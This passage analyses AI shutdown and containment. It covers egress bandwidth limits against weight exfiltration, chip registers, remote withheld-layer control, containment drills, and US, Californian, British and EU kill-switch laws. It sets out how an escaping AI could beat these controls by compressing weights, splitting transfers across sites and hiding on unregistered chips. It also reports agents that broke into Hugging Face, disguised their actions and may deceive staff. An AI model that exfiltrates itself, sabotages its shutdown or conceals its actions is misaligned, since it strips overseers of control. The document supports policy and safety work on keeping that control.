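A slow outgoing line is a partial substitute for an air gap and can keep a model's weights at known sites for a while. The minimum time needed to send the weights out is their size in bits divided by the speed of the line. For a terabyte of weights, the size is 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Outgoing line | 1 terabyte | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
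| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 35 hours |

A designer can work out the line's speed limit from the time a shutdown takes. If staff can detect the copying and stop the site within an hour, as OpenAI now aims to do for its most severe alerts, the line must carry no more than 2.2 gigabits a second to prevent a full copy of a terabyte of weights from leaving first. If the delay is five and a half hours, like OpenAI's on 19 July, the limit must be about 400 megabits a second. A line of 100 megabits a second would give staff about 22 hours, and could still carry about 60,000 text answers at once at the speed assumed in the earlier example.

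The calculation should use the smallest copy that still works well. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 1.4 at four bits. If an AI could compress a terabyte of 16-bit weights to four bits before sending them, the transfer would take five and a half hours on the 100-megabit line instead of 22.

The limit also has to apply to all the sites together. If ten sites hold the same weights and each has a 100-megabit line, an AI with access to all of them could send a tenth of the file from each and finish in a little over two hours. The developer also needs to move weights between regions for legitimate reasons, and could do so by carrying them on drives or using a separate fast line that staff connect by hand for each transfer.

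The limit has to be in equipment the AI cannot reconfigure, such as a port that cannot run any faster. Even then, it only gives people time to act and does not affect copies already running elsewhere.

### Registers, location checks and unplugging

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed ways to find the chips that could run a dangerous model. They would track chips rather than buildings because AI data centres are hard to tell from other data centres, while fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's feasibility estimates and the technological readiness grades from a later paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*.

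| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | *Technical Requirements* |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and their owners | High, under 1 year | High (tracking shipments through suppliers) |
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | High, under 1 year | High |
| Checking a chip's location by signal timing | High, 2–4 years | Low (tracking through secure hardware) |
| Concentrating chips in known sites | Advised as soon as possible | Medium |
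| Unplugging main and backup power | High, under 1 year | High (controls at the data centre) |
| Keeping weights at their training site | Medium, 1–5 years | Medium (securing weights) |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their "High" grade means that they know of no major technological hurdle, while "Low" in the later paper means that there is not even a working prototype. These different definitions explain part of the disagreement about location checks. The other difficulty is security, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have a different machine answer the signals in its place. Nvidia has reportedly given private assurance that it could track its chips, which supports the more optimistic grade but gives little indication of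 whether the tracking would withstand such an attack.

A register of AI chips can be accurate enough to make secret training difficult and still miss many places that could run a model. Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in 2024 in the low millions. Suppose there are 3 million and the register misses 1% of them, or 30,000. A secret training project would have to bring together thousands of the missing chips, but any eight with enough memory could run a model. At eight chips per copy, the 30,000 could hold 3,750 copies.

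A register also doesn't show which chips are running the dangerous model, so the authorities would have to trace the model some other way or unplug thousands of harmless sites. Companies could still own their chips but keep them in shared, monitored buildings, which would leave inspectors and emergency staff with fewer places to cover. A built-in off-switch would avoid the search altogether, but only for chips that had one.

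Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to control licensed copies without finding them. The developer withholds a small but essential part of the model, such as one layer of its calculations, and runs that part only at a monitored site. Every copy elsewhere has to contact that site for each token, so switching off the site stops them all. They rate the feasibility of this method as medium, in one to five years. The method would slow the model down. If each exchange with the site took a twentieth of a second, a copy that wrote one token at a time could write no more than 20 a second for each user. A licensee might also train a replacement for the missing part.

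These remedies are much weaker once the weights are public. *Technical Requirements* classes limits on open release as highly ready because they need no new technology, but they must be in place before the release. The paper also suggests strict identity checks on customers of cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, to make it harder for an escaped AI to rent computers or earn money to pay for them.

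### Exercises that could settle the question

The evidence favours supporters of a site shutdown while the developer still has the only copies, because every site is known and a slow outgoing connection means that copying the weights out would take hours. Sceptics have the better case once outsiders hold the weights, because a few servers are enough to run a copy and many may be abroad. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat how far AI can spread before an off-switch becomes infeasible as an open research question. They suggest that developers might withhold a model if its open release would make an off-switch impossible, and propose war games and joint exercises between countries.

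A developer could test how well it controls its models by withdrawing a harmless one from every region and licensee at once. Outside testers in several countries would keep sending it requests and record when it last answered. In a second trial, the operator would cut the power at one site without warning and leave failover switched on, to find out how much of the service kept running.

In another exercise, testers playing the part of a rogue AI would try to copy a harmless model out through the restricted line and start it on rented accelerators before the site's staff could stop the site. The staff would not know when the attempt was coming. If the testers regularly succeeded, either the line would be too fast or the staff would be responding too slowly.

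The most informative test would measure how quickly investigators can find copies that have already spread. Suppose every running copy makes one more each day, and investigators then find and stop a fraction *f* of them all. The number of copies is multiplied each day by:

2 × (1 − *f*)

If each copy makes one more a day, the number of copies falls only if investigators find and shut down more than half of them every day. If each copy made three more a day, they would have to find and shut down more than three-quarters.

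Nobody has published a figure for *f*, but governments could estimate it by hiding 100 copies of a harmless model in ordinary data centres in several countries and giving investigators the registers and powers they would have in an emergency. If the investigators found 60 copies on the first day, they could contain an AI that doubled daily, provided they kept finding 60% of its copies each day. At 10% a day, the AI would spread much faster than they could shut it down.

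## Who may order a shutdown, and what the law would require

On 27 June 2026, people at OpenAI who could have stopped a misbehaving test decided to let it run. Lawmakers disagree about who else, if anyone, should be able to overrule such a decision. The options are the company running the AI, the company that developed it, a government official and a court. Lawmakers also disagree about whether companies should have to build shutdown mechanisms before anything has gone wrong.

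### Who can act in time

The operator's staff can act fastest, but a shutdown costs the operator money, and the AI may have deceived the staff. The developer can withdraw a model from every region it serves, but it can't withdraw the model from a licensee that holds the weights. A government official has no revenue to protect but usually learns of the danger from someone else, and critics fear that officials would abuse the power for political ends. A court is harder to misuse but slower to act.

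At chemical plants, the operators are responsible for emergency shutdowns, rather than the regulator. OSHA's process safety rule, in force since 1992, covers American sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Each site must have written procedures that state the conditions requiring an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. The company must also inspect and test the shutdown equipment and have a procedure for starting up again.

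Regulators do order shutdowns when they lose confidence in an operator. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The station's own staff carried out the order, and the commission did not allow a restart until 1989. The order was a response to bad management, so it did not have to arrive within minutes.

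An AI emergency may leave less time. Suppose staff take an hour to recognise and report the danger, officials take two hours to consult and decide, and the company takes half an hour to check and carry out the order. In those three and a half hours, an AI could send a terabyte of weights over a 1-gigabit-per-second line with more than an hour to spare. An official's order is therefore a poor substitute for prompt action by the operator, though it may be the only remedy if the operator refuses to act.

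A shutdown order also works only if the recipient has the means to carry it out. Anthropic could withdraw two models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June because it already had the software controls. A data centre ordered to open breakers downstream of its batteries could not comply if it had no suitable breakers there.

### California, 2024 to 2026

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, the bill required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy they controlled. They also had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. Copies that other people had downloaded were exempt, because developers could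 not stop them.

The bill also required data centre operators with large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. This duty was closer to a hard stop than the one on developers, because the operator could have met it by cutting power to the customer's racks.

SB 1047 would have left shutdown decisions to the companies. California's attorney general could have sought an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly.

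Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to have an off-switch.

Newsom reconsidered after the incidents of summer 2026. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to report on whether several changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work. One was a "kill switch" for frontier (the most advanced) models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. Another would place such organisations inside the developers' laboratories.

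The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the agency's recommendations, which came out on 18 November. Companies would need verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input.

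The power to order a shutdown is the main change from SB 1047. The legislature would still have to decide which official holds the power, what counts as an emergency, how a company could appeal, and what the state could do about a model running in Virginia for customers in California.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). There are no verifiers yet either. Newsom's order gives the agency until May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations to apply, so independent checks of a kill switch are unlikely to start before then.

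### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others, for example through a programming interface or a hosted service.
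- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop the model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The text of the bill also requires DHS to consider requiring several graduated measures, including throttling, disabling a single capability, and moving users to a backup system. The Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) instead lists throttling among the required capabilities.

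The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any of these would count as a covered incident:

- An AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
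- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Only the second requires any harm. That allows the secretary to act early but makes the power very broad. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents sometimes disguised what they were doing. If agents did the same in ordinary use, covered incidents could be happening every day, so the secretary would often have grounds for an order. The order would still have to be proportionate, and the company could challenge it.

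A company that receives an order has to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS verifies compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The secretary has to report each order to Congress.

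A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so it would almost certainly comply. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay the fine while it argued its case. DHS could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which would take time.

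### Two incidents the bill might miss

The bill's definitions exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was exempt. The government could have replied that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test. It would be better to settle that question before an attack.

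The reporting deadline would not have helped much either, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the activity that OpenAI's responders found on 27 June had counted as an incident, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the break-in began. An independent verifier inside the laboratory, which Newsom's order contemplates, could have seen the alert the same day.

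The bill has a different gap in the Brown paper's scenario, in which a mid-sized licensee loses control of its agent. The licensee probably earns far less than $500 million from AI, so the bill would not cover it. The bill would cover the developer, but the developer has no means of stopping the licensee's copy. DHS could partly fix this, because the bill would require it to update the definitions every year and to consider how developers make their weights available.

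DW, the German broadcaster, objects more generally that the law would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. That is true of the shutdown itself, which the company's own staff would carry out. Peach Bottom's own staff also carried out its shutdown, but the regulator could inspect the station and see that the reactors were off. It is much harder to verify that a company has stopped every copy of a model.

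### The Senate bills

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would instead let the company decide when to use it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes Kennedy's attempt on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the committee as a way of delaying action.

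Leaving the switch with companies removes most of the fear of political abuse, because no official can give the order. But it provides no remedy when a company sees the danger and chooses to carry on. Paul's objection seems easier to meet, because the House bill's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most medical software unless a very large company built it on a leading model.

Neither bill has become law. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that no AI bill in Congress had a timetable for a vote. Kennedy, a Republican, told Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus" for acting, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

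Senate negotiators have also drafted a broader bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed it in that form, California might lose its shutdown power before ever using it.

### Cutting the power under existing law

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut an AI's electricity both quickly and lawfully. A court could order an unwilling data-centre operator to shut down, but that would take time. Forcing network companies to disconnect the site would involve many private firms and rely on legal powers that are unsuited to the purpose, untested, or both.

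Federal emergency powers over electricity may not cover an order to cut power to an AI data centre. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency. The secretary normally uses it to keep power flowing, for instance by ordering an old power station to stay open. Another section allows orders that protect the grid from an attack. An AI that is stealing from hospitals while drawing a steady 50 megawatts does not threaten the grid, so a utility told to disconnect it could reasonably challenge the order in court.

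Since 2025, Texas law has required new data centres and other users of at least 75 megawatts to have equipment for curtailing their supply when the grid operator has to impose emergency power cuts. Owners must install it before they connect to the grid. The law was written for electricity shortages, and backup batteries and generators would keep an AI running during a cut. But it shows that a legislature can decide in advance who may give the order and what equipment owners must have.

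Colgan and colleagues fault current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The House bill fits that description because it specifies whom the secretary must consult but leaves open whether the company cuts the power, unloads the model or merely blocks its customers.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have created a last-resort power to shut down AI. The bill itself, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let a minister give regulated companies binding directions when a threat to their systems endangers national security. A minister might be able to use those directions against an AI that had taken over a British data centre. The directions would suit a case less well if the data centre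 was working normally and the AI inside it was attacking somebody else.

The government rejected the amendment on the grounds that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". This is a weak argument against a power to stop a single model or site, which is what most of the emergencies in the research papers would call for. It is a good argument against switching off all AI, since hospitals and banks would lose services they use and models hosted abroad would keep running.

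The European Union already has a stop requirement in law, though it does not apply yet. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must build in a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the people overseeing the system bring it to a halt in a safe state. The system's user assigns those people, and they decide whether to stop it. The list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in electricity, gas and water supply and in critical digital infrastructure. Being powerful does not by itself put a general-purpose model on the list.

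Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### The texts as an engineer would read them

The table compares three of these texts with the rules for industrial plants.

| Text | Time allowed for the stop | Separation from the AI | Testing | Restart |
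|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Promptly" | Not required | Yearly outside audit of compliance | No conditions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No limit | Not required | None required; checks after an order | No conditions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No limit | Not required | Only the Act's general testing before sale | No conditions |
| Industrial rules (IEC 61511, ISO 13850, OSHA) | Short enough to prevent the accident | Protection separate from control | Regular tests of the whole function | Manual reset, written procedure |

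The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve its records, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable", but it sets no deadline for the shutdown itself. A legislature could set one by calculating how much time is available, as with the gas vessel, whose shutdown valve had to close within the 30 seconds that the rising pressure allowed. Nobody has done the equivalent calculation for these laws. If an AI can copy its weights out in 13 minutes, a company has to be able to block the outside connections in less than that.

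**Separation.** The House bill makes an AI's sabotage of its own shutdown a covered incident, but does not require the switch to withstand sabotage. A company could meet the requirement with a shutdown command on the same network as the AI, protected by a password that the AI might find. None of the three texts requires a hard stop, although SB 1047's duty on computing clusters would have encouraged one.

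**Testing.** Newsom's order comes closest to industrial practice here, because it contemplates continuing independent checks that the switch works. The House bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch, and a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company might therefore discover a defect only when the switch fails in an emergency, and it would face no penalty if it then fixed the defect within 30 days. Non-public information that companies submit would also stay confidential, whereas reactor owners have to account publicly for reactor trips.

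**Safe state and restart.** Article 14 is the only one of the three that requires a safe state. For AI in a waterworks, this rightly makes the designer consider what happens to the pumps when the AI stops. SB 1047 and the House bill are looser, telling companies or officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. None of the three sets conditions for switching the AI back on. An order under the House bill would have no expiry date, and the secretary would not have to say what the company must fix before resuming.

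A rule modelled on those for industrial plants might require a site to cut power to every accelerator running the model within five minutes of an order, whatever commands the AI sends. The company would have to pass 29 consecutive drills, the number needed to show SIL 1. After a shutdown, the model would stay off until an independent verifier had accepted an explanation of what went wrong. The House bill would let DHS write such a rule. But DHS would have to issue the binding rules within 90 days of enactment and would have 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting down AI, so companies might have to build the switch before those standards are published.
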